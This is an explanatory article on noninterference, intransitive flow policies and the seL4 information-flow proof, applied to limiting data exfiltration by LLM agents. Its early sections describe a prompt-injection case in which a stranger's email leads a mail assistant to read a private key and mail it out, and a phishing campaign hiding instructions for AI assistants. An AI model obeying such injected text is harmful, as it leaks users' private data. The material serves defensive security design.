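# Noninterference proofs for separation kernels and data exfiltration by LLM agents

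## Agents, untrusted text and separation kernels

A separation kernel is a small operating-system kernel that divides one computer into partitions, each a set of programs and memory that the kernel treats as one unit. It lets data pass between partitions only along channels that the system's designers have declared. Researchers have proved that the C code of one such kernel, seL4, enforces this separation. They proved a form of noninterference, the property that what one party does or knows does not affect what another party can observe.

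An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly queries a large language model (LLM) and carries out the tool calls it outputs, such as reading a file or sending a message. Many agents handle private data and also read text written by strangers. Models sometimes follow instructions in such text, and the agent can then send out private data in its next message. Computer scientists have worked on confining untrusted programs since the 1970s, and proofs about kernels are among their strongest results. How far such a proof can limit what an agent leaks depends on how agents work and on what counts as a limit.

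### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that turns a model into an agent:

1. The program assembles a context, which is the whole text the model receives in one query. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's task, a description of each available tool, and everything that has happened so far.
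2. The model replies with either an answer in ordinary language or a request to call a tool, with arguments of its own choosing. Both are sequences of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the format of the reply lets the program tell them apart.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the tool, or declines to.
4. The program adds the request and its result to the context and goes back to the first step. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of asking for a tool.

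The program executes the model's tool calls, so ordinary code can always block a call before it takes effect. The program also keeps the context as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). But before every query it joins the list into one string, which the model reads.

An example is a mail assistant with three tools. One reads files in the user's private folder, one reads the user's incoming mail, and one sends mail to any address. One of the private files holds a 128-bit cryptographic key. Anyone who knows the user's address can send the user mail.

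Suppose the user asks for a summary of today's mail about the budget to be sent to a manager. On the first query, the context holds the developer's instructions, the task and the tool descriptions, and the model outputs a tool call to read the mail. The program fetches four messages and adds their text to the context. On the second query, the model outputs a call to send a summary to the manager's address, and the program sends it. On the third, the model outputs a message that the task is finished. During the second and third queries, all four messages, including any from strangers, are in the same string as the user's request.

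### Prompt injection and exfiltration

In a prompt injection, the model obeys instructions in text that the agent should only have read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), an article on a defence from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an assistant that receives an email telling it to forward the user's mail to a third party.

In the running example, a stranger sends one of the four messages and asks for the key. If the model complies, it requests the file, and the program reads it and adds the key to the context. The model then requests a message containing the key, addressed to the stranger, and the program sends it. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Each step is a normal turn of the loop. The operating system has no bug, and the assistant has permission for every call it makes.

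Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give less weight to instructions in data, or by marking the data as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the problem. He describes the model as an "inherently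 confusable deputy", a component whose privileges can be exploited by someone with fewer privileges. He advises putting most of the effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

Lowering the odds of a successful attack is useful, but it doesn't guarantee security, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security. He considers an agent open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all three, and the mailbox alone supplies the first two. Removing any one of them stops the theft but also makes the assistant much less useful.

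Mail assistants already face this threat. In October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* on a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Individual emails contained both a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### Confidentiality and integrity

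Confidentiality limits where secret data may go, while integrity limits what untrusted data may influence. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll system, where confidentiality keeps employees from finding out the boss's salary and integrity keeps them from changing their own.

The theft of the key violates integrity first and then confidentiality. A stranger's text influences which file the assistant opens and whom it writes to, and the secret then reaches someone who should not have it.

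Integrity and confidentiality can also fail separately. The hidden instructions in the Barracuda campaign could lead an assistant to present a fraudulent message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. That is a failure of integrity, but no secret has left the mailbox at that point. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* gives an example of the opposite case. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't yet allowed to see the figures, has written to ask about them out of curiosity. A helpful agent might well send Marco the figures, leaking them without any attack.

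Costa and colleagues accordingly use two rules. The integrity rule permits a consequential tool call only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality rule permits a call that sends data out only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality rule does not prevent injection by itself. A stranger could still get the assistant to send nonsense to the manager, but the key would not reach the stranger's address. With only the integrity rule, the assistant could still leak data by mistake, though a stranger could not provoke the leak. The confidentiality rule is therefore the one that directly limits exfiltration.

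### Labels and joins

To apply rules like these, a program must track where each piece of data came from and how secret it is. It can record both in a label attached to the data. The standard theory comes from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* and has three parts: a set of labels, a relation that specifies which labels may flow to which others, and an operation for labelling the result when a program combines data.

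A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B. For confidentiality, two labels are enough to start with. They are ordered public ⊑ secret, so public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. For integrity, the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data does no harm in a place whose contents nobody relies on, whereas a stranger's text in a trusted place would be mistaken for the user's own. Pairing one label from each order gives four combined labels.

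| Label | Example in the mail assistant | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| public, trusted | the user's request | all four labels |
| secret, trusted | the file with the key | secret, trusted; secret, untrusted |
| public, untrusted | a stranger's message | public, untrusted; secret, untrusted |
| secret, untrusted | a context holding both the key and the stranger's message | secret, untrusted only |

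Information may not flow between the two middle labels in either direction. The table therefore already rules out the theft, because the key is secret and a message to a stranger is public and untrusted.

The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is the lowest label to which both A and B may flow. With pairs, one takes the join of each half separately:

(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

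When two inputs are joined, the result is as secret as the more secret input and as untrusted as the less trusted one. A join never moves data down the order, toward less secret or more trusted, so adding trusted text to a context that contains a stranger's message does not make the context trusted again. Moving down requires deliberate relabelling, called declassification when it makes secret data less secret and endorsement when it makes untrusted data trusted.

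This kind of labelling is deliberately pessimistic. Sandhu's rule is that one must assume a flow happens if it could happen and nobody knows what the program does inside. A stranger's message that only proposes lunch on Friday lowers the context's trust as much as an attack would. Costa and colleagues treat the model the same way and label its reply with the join of all the labels in the context, because they have no precise way to track labels through a model.

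Real systems often label data with a list of permitted readers instead of "secret". The join of two labels is then the intersection of their lists, since data from two sources should go only to people who could read both. In Microsoft's example, Priya's message has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex may read a reply based on both, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

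### Separation kernels and the trusted computing base

A separation kernel works on much coarser units than labels, which can follow a single field of a tool's result. Rushby (1981) introduced the idea in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* because earlier secure kernels tried to impose one security policy on a whole computer. Ordinary services such as printing could not work under that policy, so designers exempted them and then had to show that the exempt programs were safe too. Rushby proposed that the kernel enforce no such policy and only give each partition an environment that its programs cannot distinguish from a separate machine, connected to the others by known communication lines. Particular components inside partitions decide what may travel over those lines. Because the kernel does so little, it can be very small. Rushby's example, the Secure User Environment, ran on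 a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For Rushby, it consists of the kernel and any programs that have special trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, UC San Diego and five other institutions, applies the same division to agents. Its trusted computing base includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, the component that checks each action against the policy and, in systems that use labels, the machinery for handling them. The model is outside, and the paper assumes nothing about its behaviour, much as operating systems are designed without assumptions about the programs they run. A guarantee based on this division holds even if a prompt injection succeeds, but not if the policy is badly written,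 and correct enforcement is no evidence that the policy matches what the user wanted.

### Three meanings of "bound"

A claim that some mechanism "bounds exfiltration" could mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

It could mean that no information flows at all. For the mail assistant, nothing in the private files would affect what leaves the machine. One could do this by putting the program that reads the files and the program that sends mail into separate partitions with no direct or indirect channel between them. Rushby thought total isolation much easier to verify than a mixture of permitted and forbidden channels. It is also very restrictive, because the assistant could never send a contract from the private folder to a lawyer, even if the user asked it to.

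Separation could also mean that information flows only along approved routes. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One component handles readable data on the computer's side, and another handles the network. They must communicate, because packets need headers that the network can read. So user data goes through the encryption unit, headers go through a bypass, and a small program called the censor checks that whatever uses the bypass looks like legitimate protocol traffic. No other channel may exist. Sandhu describes the same pattern in terms of labels. Secret data may flow to a sanitizing process, which may send data to a public place, but secret data may not flow there directly. Denning's lattice cannot express this, because in a lattice A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C always imply A ⊑ C. Designers usually treat such routes as exceptions.

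In the mail assistant, the approved route might be a gateway that checks each recipient against a list the user wrote. A proof could then establish that file contents reach the outside only through the gateway. The proof would not cover what the gateway lets through, so the gateway becomes part of the trusted computing base. If it approves a message containing the key, the key leaks even though the proof still holds.

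The remaining meaning is a limit on how many bits can get out. Rushby's censor cuts the rate of leakage through the bypass to what he calls an acceptable level, though illicit use is still possible. Costa and colleagues count the bits coming in from untrusted text, to limit its influence on the agent. If a program accepts only a yes or no drawn from that text, the text can influence the agent by at most one bit.

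The same arithmetic applies to secrets, since an output with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. If the assistant may answer strangers only with one of four fixed replies, each reply reveals at most 2 bits, and 64 replies are enough to carry the 128-bit key. If a stranger can also notice that no reply came, there are five possible outcomes, and the limit per occasion rises to about 2.3 bits. A limit per message therefore does little to protect a secret unless the number of messages is also limited.

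The harm from leaking a given number of bits depends on the secret. An attacker who learns k bits of the 128-bit key has 2^(128−k) candidates left. Eight leaked bits leave 2^120, far too many to search, while a hundred leave 2^28, or about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. But if the private folder also records whether a company will accept a takeover bid, one leaked bit reveals the answer.

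## What noninterference says

Noninterference is the strictest kind of bound and allows no information to flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced its exact definition. Definitions that allow some flow are modified versions of this one.

### A machine and a policy

Goguen and Meseguer keep the system apart from the policy. The system is what a computer does, and the policy is what its users need it not to do. They model the system as a state machine with four sets:

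- users, who may be people or running programs
- states, where a state is everything the machine holds at one moment
- commands
- outputs, such as the contents of a screen

The function do(s, u, c) gives the state that follows s when user u issues command c, and out(s, u) gives what user u sees in state s. The machine starts in a fixed state s₀. Permission checks are part of do, so if u has no right to issue c, do(s, u, c) is s. The machine is deterministic, so the same commands in the same order always lead to the same state and outputs.

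A policy is a set of noninterference assertions. Each assertion names two groups of users, G and G′, and requires that G not interfere with G′. Isolating a group completely takes two assertions, one for each direction. Goguen and Meseguer note that Rushby wanted to prove this kind of isolation for his separation kernel. An assertion can also name particular commands. For example, if only a security officer should be able to change permissions, the assertion is that permission-changing commands from anyone else have no effect on what any user sees.

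The same machine can satisfy one policy and violate another. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: find out what a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model satisfies the requirement. They regard only the last stage as purely mathematical.

### Purging a sequence of commands

To define interference exactly, Goguen and Meseguer compare two sequences of commands. Let w be any finite sequence of commands, each paired with the user who issued it. Then purge_G(w) is what remains of w after deleting every command issued by a member of G. Write run(w) for the state that the machine reaches from s₀ after w. G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

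out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge_G(w)), u)

The left side is what u sees after everything that happened, and the right side is what u would have seen if G had done nothing.

A simple example is a machine with two users, High and Low. High handles secrets that Low must not learn, so the policy is that High must not interfere with Low. Each user has a single command, which adds 1 to a counter. In one version, they share a counter that Low can see. In the other, each has a separate counter, and Low sees only its own. Let w be the sequence in which High adds 1, Low adds 1, and High adds 1 again.

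| | Shared counter | Separate counters (High's, Low's) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 |
| High adds 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Low adds 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| High adds 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| What Low sees after w | 3 | 1 |
| What Low sees after the purged sequence | 1 | 1 |

Purging High's commands leaves only Low's one command. On the shared counter, Low sees 3 after the full sequence and 1 after the purged one, so High interferes with Low. Low knows that it added 1 only once, so it can work out that High added 1 twice. High could also use the counter to send a secret bit on purpose, by adding 1 if the bit is 1 and doing nothing if it is 0. With separate counters, Low sees 1 whatever High does.

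The assertion restricts influence in only one direction, from High to Low. If High's screen showed both of the separate counters, Low's commands would affect what High sees, and the machine would still satisfy the policy.

A single sequence w for which the outputs don't match refutes noninterference, as happened with the shared counter. But the matching outputs on the separate counters prove very little, because the definition requires a match for every w, and there are infinitely many.

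### From single steps to every sequence

Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, solved this problem with an unwinding theorem, which replaces the condition on whole sequences with conditions on single steps. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version with three conditions. Whoever does the proof first chooses a relation s ~ t, meaning that the states s and t look the same to Low. It must be an equivalence relation, so if s looks like t and t looks like r, then s looks like r. For the counter machines, the three conditions are:

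1. Output consistency: if s ~ t, then Low sees the same output in s and in t.
2. Step consistency: if s ~ t and the same user issues the same command in both, the two resulting states also look the same to Low.
3. Local respect: if High issues a command in state s, the resulting state looks the same to Low as s did.

These conditions imply noninterference for command sequences of every length, meaning that run(w) ~ run(purge(w)) for every sequence w, where purge deletes High's commands. Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* gives a short proof by induction, adding one command to the sequence at a time.

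For the empty sequence, both sides are s₀. Now suppose the claim holds for some sequence w, and append one more command c. There are two cases.

- If High issued c, purging deletes it, so the purged run stays where it was. The full run moves to a new state, but by local respect this state looks the same to Low as the one before it. The two runs still look alike.
- If Low issued c, both runs carry it out. They looked alike before c, so by step consistency they look alike after it.

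The claim therefore holds however long the sequence gets. Output consistency then gives equal outputs, which is what the definition requires.

For the separate counters, let s ~ t mean that Low's counter has the same value in s and t. Output consistency holds because Low sees only that counter. Step consistency and local respect hold because Low's command adds 1 to equal values and High's command leaves Low's counter unchanged. These three checks cover every possible sequence of commands. No such relation exists for the shared counter. Low sees the count, so output consistency requires that states with different counts be unrelated, but local respect requires that each state be related to the one that follows when High adds 1.

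Step consistency catches delayed leaks. Suppose High's command sets a hidden flag, and Low's next command copies the flag to Low's screen. High's command doesn't immediately change the screen. But two states that differ only in the flag lead to different screens after Low's command, so step consistency and output consistency together require them to count as different for Low. High's command changes one of these states into the other, so it fails local respect.

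Rushby also proves a converse, that every machine satisfying noninterference has a relation that meets all three conditions. Finding that relation can take a lot of ingenuity, since it has to account for everything that could affect Low's later outputs.

### When information must pass through an intermediary

This definition is too strict for a policy that lets A send data to C only through B. In the mail assistant, A could be the private folder, B the gateway that checks recipients, and C the outside world. Such a policy is intransitive because A may send to B and B may send to C, but A may not send to C directly.

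Suppose A puts the number 7 in B's inbox and B forwards the contents of its inbox to C, so C sees 7. If we purge A's command, B forwards an empty inbox and C sees nothing. The outputs differ, so the definition counts this as interference even though the number took the approved route. Dropping the requirement that A not interfere with C would permit this flow, but it would also let A write to C directly.

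Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt components like B from the policy and wanted a precise policy for them too. Their 1982 method for stating one was wrong, as Rushby recounts, and they recognised this in 1984. Rushby instead adopts Haigh and Young's definition from later in the 1980s, which changes what the purge deletes.

The new purge works backwards from the end of the sequence and keeps a list of the parties whose actions may still affect C. The list starts with only C. At each command, the purge checks whether the user who issued it may send data to anyone on the list. If so, it keeps the command and adds the user to the list. If not, it deletes the command.

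Take the sequence in which A puts 7 in B's inbox, B forwards the inbox to C, and A puts 9 in the inbox. Working backwards:

1. A puts 9 in the inbox. Only C is on the list, and A may not send to C, so the purge deletes this command.
2. B forwards the inbox. B may send to C, so this command stays and B joins the list.
3. A puts 7 in the inbox. A may send to B, so this command stays.

C must therefore see what it would have seen if A had never put 9 in the inbox. If forwarding only copies the inbox to C, C sees 7 in both cases, and the sequence shows no violation. If A's command also wrote its number straight to C's screen, C would see 9 after the full sequence and 7 after the purged one. For transitive policies, Rushby proves that the old and new purges delete the same commands, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case.

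The unwinding theorem needs only one change. Step consistency now applies to two states only if they look the same both to the observer and to the user who issues the command. Rushby illustrates this with four parties. Two each set a register, one to 1 and the other to 2. An adder stores the sum in a third register, which a reader outputs. The adder's command changes what the reader sees in a way that depends on registers hidden from the reader. Ordinary step consistency forbids that, but the weaker condition allows it because the adder can see those registers. If the reader output the sum directly, without the adder, the machine would still fail, since setting either register would then change what the reader sees. Rushby checked the new theorem's proof mechanically with the EHDM verification system.

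A computer can meet these conditions by controlling access to memory. Rushby assumes three things about every command: its output depends only on locations its user may read, any new value it stores depends only on those same locations, and it changes only locations its user may write to. The policy then holds if, whenever one user can write to a location that another can read, the policy lets the first send data to the second. One can check this requirement directly against a table of permissions, which is why such theorems suit kernels.

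The theorem constrains the route information takes but not what B sends, which Rushby treats as a separate problem. The definition is even more permissive, because once B issues any command, the new purge keeps everything A did earlier. After the gateway has sent a single harmless reply, the definition allows C to learn everything the private folder had supplied by then, including the key.

Van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition also allows flows contrary to the intuition behind it. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) describes one of these as a covert channel based on the order of actions. Suppose that two senders, A₁ and A₂, each have their own intermediary, B₁ and B₂, and both intermediaries report to C. If A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂ act in that order, the purge keeps all four actions in the original order. The definition therefore allows C's observations to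 depend on which sender acted first. But B₁ has information only about A₁, and B₂ only about A₂, so neither could have passed on the order.

Rushby's step conditions for unwinding are stricter than the definition he used them to prove. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, they exactly match van der Meyden's stronger definition, TA-security. A system proved secure by unwinding therefore does not have the ordering channel.

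### Pairs of runs and arbitrary programs

Many security rules apply to each run of a system separately. Access control, for example, requires every operation in a run to be within the rights of whoever requested it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such rules trace properties, where a trace is the record of one run. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what happens in another run.

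Suppose a log records that High added 1, Low added 1, High added 1, and Low then read 3. The insecure shared counter produces this log, but so does a secure counter that starts at 2 and ignores High's commands. The difference between them appears only in another run, without High's commands, where Low reads 1 on the shared counter and 3 on the other.

For the same reason, a monitor that reads the mail assistant's log can detect a message to a forbidden address, but it can't determine from the log alone whether the wording of a permitted message depends on the key. Labels avoid this problem by blocking any message to a stranger once the key is in the context, whether or not the key affected the text.

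Two runs are enough to show a violation in a deterministic machine. One can therefore pair two copies of a program, give them the same Low inputs and different High inputs, and try to prove that their Low outputs never differ. Clarkson and Schneider show that this turns noninterference into an ordinary trace property of the combined system. Unwinding uses the same idea, since its relation compares two states.

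Properties of this kind can also fail when programmers turn a specification into code. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. But a program can meet this specification and still leak the bit by always outputting it. A proof about a kernel's design therefore does not automatically carry over to its C code. The seL4 proof uses a variant of noninterference that does carry over.

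The words "for every sequence w" also make the property apply to any program that High might run. In this model a program is just a source of commands, and the definition covers every sequence of commands it could issue. Nobody has to inspect or trust the program. Low can run any program too, including one that reacts to what it sees, because what it sees does not depend on High.

Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes noninterference as a worst-case approach. It covers a High program that deliberately tries to signal to Low, and it assumes that attackers know exactly how the system works. If an LLM agent takes High's place, the guarantee holds even when the model obeys a prompt injection or picks its tool calls at random, because either behavior only changes the sequence of commands it issues.

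McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* points out that the original noninterference model treats programs as a fixed part of the machine and counts only the data they receive as input. McLean argues that programs should be explicit input too, because otherwise a proof could depend on what one particular High program does and might no longer hold if someone replaced that program.

### What counts as an output

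The definition compares outputs, and the person who builds the model decides what the outputs are. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the function `out` contains all the information the system gives its users. They acknowledge that users can probably learn things by means outside the system, but do not try to describe those means.

Suppose the machine with separate counters takes a second to carry out each of High's commands, and Low has to wait while it does. If out contains only the value of Low's counter, the proof of noninterference is correct, but Low can still count High's commands by timing the waits. If the modeller adds the waiting time to out, the machine no longer satisfies noninterference. The original definition leaves out time and probability, which Ryan calls "wholly unrealistic, but we have to start somewhere". Some later variants include probability, while others deliberately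 ignore whether a program finishes.

Error messages are outputs too. Ryan gives an example in which a user with low clearance tries to create a file, and the system refuses because a secret file already has that name. The refusal reveals that the secret file exists. Goguen and Meseguer's definition forbids this if its output function, out, includes such replies. If a file did not exist at the start, and other users' commands on it must not interfere with this user, the user must always get the answer that it doesn't exist. One solution is to let two files have the same name at different levels of secrecy.

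The definition can also be too strict about outputs. When High sends an encrypted message over a public network, changing the message changes the ciphertext, which Low can see. This counts as interference even if, as Ryan notes, the encryption is strong enough that Low learns nothing useful. A designer can permit this flow by making the encryption unit an intermediary in an intransitive policy, but the strength of the encryption must then be shown separately.

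The choice of inputs matters just as much, because purging removes only commands. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists as an implicit assumption that the initial state contains no sensitive information. Suppose the mail assistant's 128-bit key is already on the disk in s₀. The full run and the purged run then start with the same key. A machine that showed the key to every stranger at all times would pass the test, since its outputs would be identical in both runs. To protect the key, the modeller must treat storing it as one of High's commands, so that the purged run does not contain the key.

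Secrets that the system produces itself are harder to cover. McLean gives the example of a machine that turns a public starting value into a secret cryptographic key. High never issues a command, so there is nothing to purge, and the machine could send a copy of every key to Low without violating noninterference. He also mentions a more ordinary case, systems that analyse market data, whose results can be secret even if all their input was public.

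## How a separation kernel is proved to separate

Proving noninterference for a real kernel means connecting the definition to the code that runs. Rushby outlined a way to do this in 1981. He wanted partitions to look like separate machines joined by known communication lines. Showing directly that no other lines exist is awkward, so he proposed cutting the known ones and proving that the partitions are then completely isolated.

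In software, a line is an object that one partition writes and another reads. Cutting the line means replacing that object with two new ones, so that the sender refers to X₁ and the receiver to X₂. If the partitions are then isolated, the original object was their only channel.

Rushby called his method for proving isolation Proof of Separability. A partition's view of the real machine is the state its own private machine would appear to be in. When the kernel carries out an operation for partition Red, Red's view must change exactly as a private machine would have changed, and partition Black's view must not change at all. Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. The effect of Red's devices on Red's view may depend only on that view and on what the devices do. Other partitions' devices may not affect Red's view. The output of Red's devices and the kernel's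 next operation for Red may each depend only on Red's view.

Earlier projects had checked kernels by marking each variable with its owner and requiring operations for Red to access only Red's variables. Rushby pointed out that this check rejects a separation kernel's most basic operation, switching from Red to Black, because the kernel must access both sets of registers to save Red's and load Black's. The switch is secure because of the values it leaves behind, which a check on variable names can't detect.

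His example kernel, the Secure User Environment, also avoided several problems by leaving features out. The partitions ran in turn, and each had a fixed region of memory. Each device belonged permanently to one partition and could not access memory by itself. The seL4 proof relies on similar restrictions.

### Capabilities and the initial thread

*seL4*, a 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presented what they believed to be the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose microkernel. A microkernel provides only an operating system's most basic functions and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. Traditional separation kernels typically offer programs no kernel services after start-up, but programs inside a partition on the seL4 microkernel can still allocate memory and send one another messages. A partition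 can also hold a modified version of Linux with all its applications.

Access in seL4 depends on capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a thread, a page of memory or a message endpoint, with a set of rights over that object. The kernel stores the capabilities and programs refer to them by address, so a program can't forge one. If a program makes up an address that holds no capability, the kernel rejects it. A thread without a capability for another thread cannot stop it or read its registers.

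The kernel has no security policy. When it starts, it passes control to an initial thread that has complete authority over the machine. This thread creates the partitions, gives each one its capabilities, sets up the channels between them and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from then on. If the initial thread gave out the wrong capabilities, seL4 would enforce the wrong policy.

### From capabilities to a flow policy

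Murray and colleagues illustrate a configured system with two partitions, where communication goes only from partition 1 to partition 2. Partition 1 can read and write a page of memory, and partition 2 has a capability to read the same page. Partition 2 also has an asynchronous endpoint, a mailbox whose senders never wait for a receiver. Partition 1 may send to the endpoint, and partition 2 may receive from it.

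These rights form a graph, the access-control policy, with a node for each partition and an arrow for each right. An arrow marked "send" goes from partition 1 to partition 2, and an arrow marked "read" goes from partition 2 to partition 1. The "read" arrow points against the flow of information, because reading brings data to the reader. The access-control graph is therefore not yet a flow policy.

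To derive an information flow policy, Murray and colleagues first compute each partition's extent, which is everything the partition can learn about directly, including what the kernel reveals in system call results. The policy then allows information to flow from one partition to another if the first can affect anything in the second's extent.

| | Extent | Can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Partition 1 | partition 1 | partitions 1 and 2 |
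| Partition 2 | partitions 1 and 2 | partition 2 |

Partition 1 can affect things in partition 2's extent, so information may flow from 1 to 2. Partition 2 can affect only itself and is not in partition 1's extent, so no information may flow back.

The graph is useful only if it stays accurate while programs run. In an earlier seL4 proof, completed in 2011, Sewell and colleagues showed that no partition in a suitably configured system ever gains authority beyond what the graph gives it. This requires that partitions cannot pass capabilities to each other, because otherwise one could give another a new right. The proof also showed that the running thread's capabilities authorise every change to the system's state.

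### The scheduler

The flow policy has one more member, the scheduler, which decides which partition runs. The policy must let information flow from the scheduler to every partition, since a program can detect that it is running. If any partition could also influence the scheduler, the scheduler would be a channel from that partition to all the others. For example, if the scheduler let Low run only when High had nothing to do, a program in Low could detect whether High was busy.

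seL4's original scheduler was known not to isolate partitions, so Murray and colleagues added a new one. It goes through the partitions in a fixed order and gives each a fixed amount of time. Within a partition, threads still compete by priority, but their competition affects only who uses that partition's own time. The choice of the next partition depends only on the schedule.

To model time, the proof treats everything that a partition does between two timer ticks as one step. The kernel can interrupt a long system call at certain points, and how many of these points the call passes can depend on the caller's private data. If each part of the call were a separate step, the model's clock would appear to reveal that data. The proof can combine the steps because no other partition can look at the clock until it runs.

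### The property proved

The seL4 theorem uses nonleakage, a variant of intransitive noninterference derived from a definition by David von Oheimb. Nonleakage protects what the other partitions contain, and it does not delete commands and compare what remains, as the purge definitions do. Requiring that a partition's steps go unnoticed would make little sense, because the schedule is fixed and every partition may know it, so each can already work out how many steps the others have taken.

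The definition compares two states, s and t, that the system could reach. For a partition p and a number of steps n, let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions from which information may reach p during the next n steps. Nonleakage then requires the following for every n, p, s and t:

If s and t agree on the scheduler's state and on everything visible to the partitions in sources(n, s, p), then the contents visible to p are the same n steps after s as n steps after t.

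In the two-partition example, partition 2 is never a source for partition 1. If two runs start from states that differ only in partition 2's private memory, partition 1 must therefore have identical contents in both, however long the system runs.

When information passes through an intermediary, the order in which partitions run affects which ones count as sources. Suppose the mail assistant's private folder, gateway and network connection are three partitions, and information may flow from folder to gateway and from gateway to network. If the folder runs before the gateway, the folder is a source for the network, because the gateway can pass on what it has just received. If the gateway runs before the folder, the folder is not a source, because its data has reached the gateway at most. The network's contents after those two steps must then not depend on the folder's data.

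Murray and colleagues proved nonleakage by unwinding, which reduces it to a condition on single steps. After each step, the contents of a partition p may depend only on what p and the scheduler contained before the step, and on what the running partition contained if the policy lets it send to p.

If the running partition may not send to p, the proof only has to show that the step leaves p unchanged, which follows from Sewell and colleagues' result about authorised changes. If it may send to p, the proof must show that the kernel uses only information it is allowed to reveal. This second case took most of the work, although tools automated much of it because most kernel functions never read another partition's data. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, an earlier paper on the method, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported covering 98% of the functions in seL4's specification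 in less than 15 person-months.

The switch between partitions was one of two parts of the proof that needed more attention, and Rushby had found the older technique inadequate for it. On Arm processors, all threads in seL4 shared a page of memory that held information about the running thread. The proof had to show that after a switch, nothing from the previous partition remained in this page or in the processor's registers.

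The other was sending a message to an asynchronous endpoint. To deliver the message, the kernel has to read the endpoint, which belongs to the receiver. If the result of the call depended on whether a thread was waiting there, information about the receiver would reach the sender through a channel meant to be one-way. Murray and colleagues went through every state the endpoint could be in and proved that the call returns the same result to the sender in each one. They count these among the hardest proofs of the project.

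### From the specification to 8,830 lines of C

All of this reasoning was about seL4's abstract specification, not directly about its C code. The specification describes what the kernel does in 4,970 lines of the logic used by Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. An older proof, completed in 2009, shows that the 8,830 lines of C refine the specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification allows. Murray and colleagues say that proof took about 25 person-years.

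Many security properties do not survive refinement. For example, Clarkson and Schneider give a specification that allows a program to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The specification satisfies a definition of security that only compares sets of possible outputs, but a program that refines the specification can leak the bit.

That specification fails nonleakage from the start. Nonleakage requires p's contents to match in every pair of outcomes, one following s and one following t. Since s and t can be the same state, p's contents must match even between two outcomes of a single state. The specification may therefore leave a choice open only if no partition can observe how the code resolves it. This rules out "output 0 or 1", since an implementation could use a secret to choose between them.

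Murray and colleagues proved that this strictness is enough. The C code can reach only states and take only steps that the specification allows. The condition on single steps holds for all of the specification's states and steps, so it also holds for the code's.

The proof required a more detailed specification. In several places, the kernel used details of its own memory to make choices that programs could observe, while the specification allowed either choice. Each of these counted as a potential leak in the proof, so Murray and colleagues had to write the actual behaviour into the specification and repair the older proofs to match, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. They still estimate that working on the specification saved roughly nine-tenths of the effort of reasoning about the C code directly.

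### The threat model

The theorem concerns a physically secured computer with one processor and trustworthy hardware. The computer may access untrusted networks and run programs whose owners distrust each other.

After start-up, all code outside the kernel is malicious and works together to break the flow policy. The attackers may run any instructions and try any kernel call. They know the system's configuration and all its code, including the kernel's. The only thing they don't know is the contents of the partitions they are attacking, which they try to read or infer.

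These assumptions cover an LLM agent that obeys a stranger's message. But the attackers can also cooperate along permitted routes, and an intermediary may pass on everything it receives without violating the policy.

The theorem covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information in memory, a register or kernel data where another can read it. It does not cover timing channels, which Murray and colleagues leave to other techniques.

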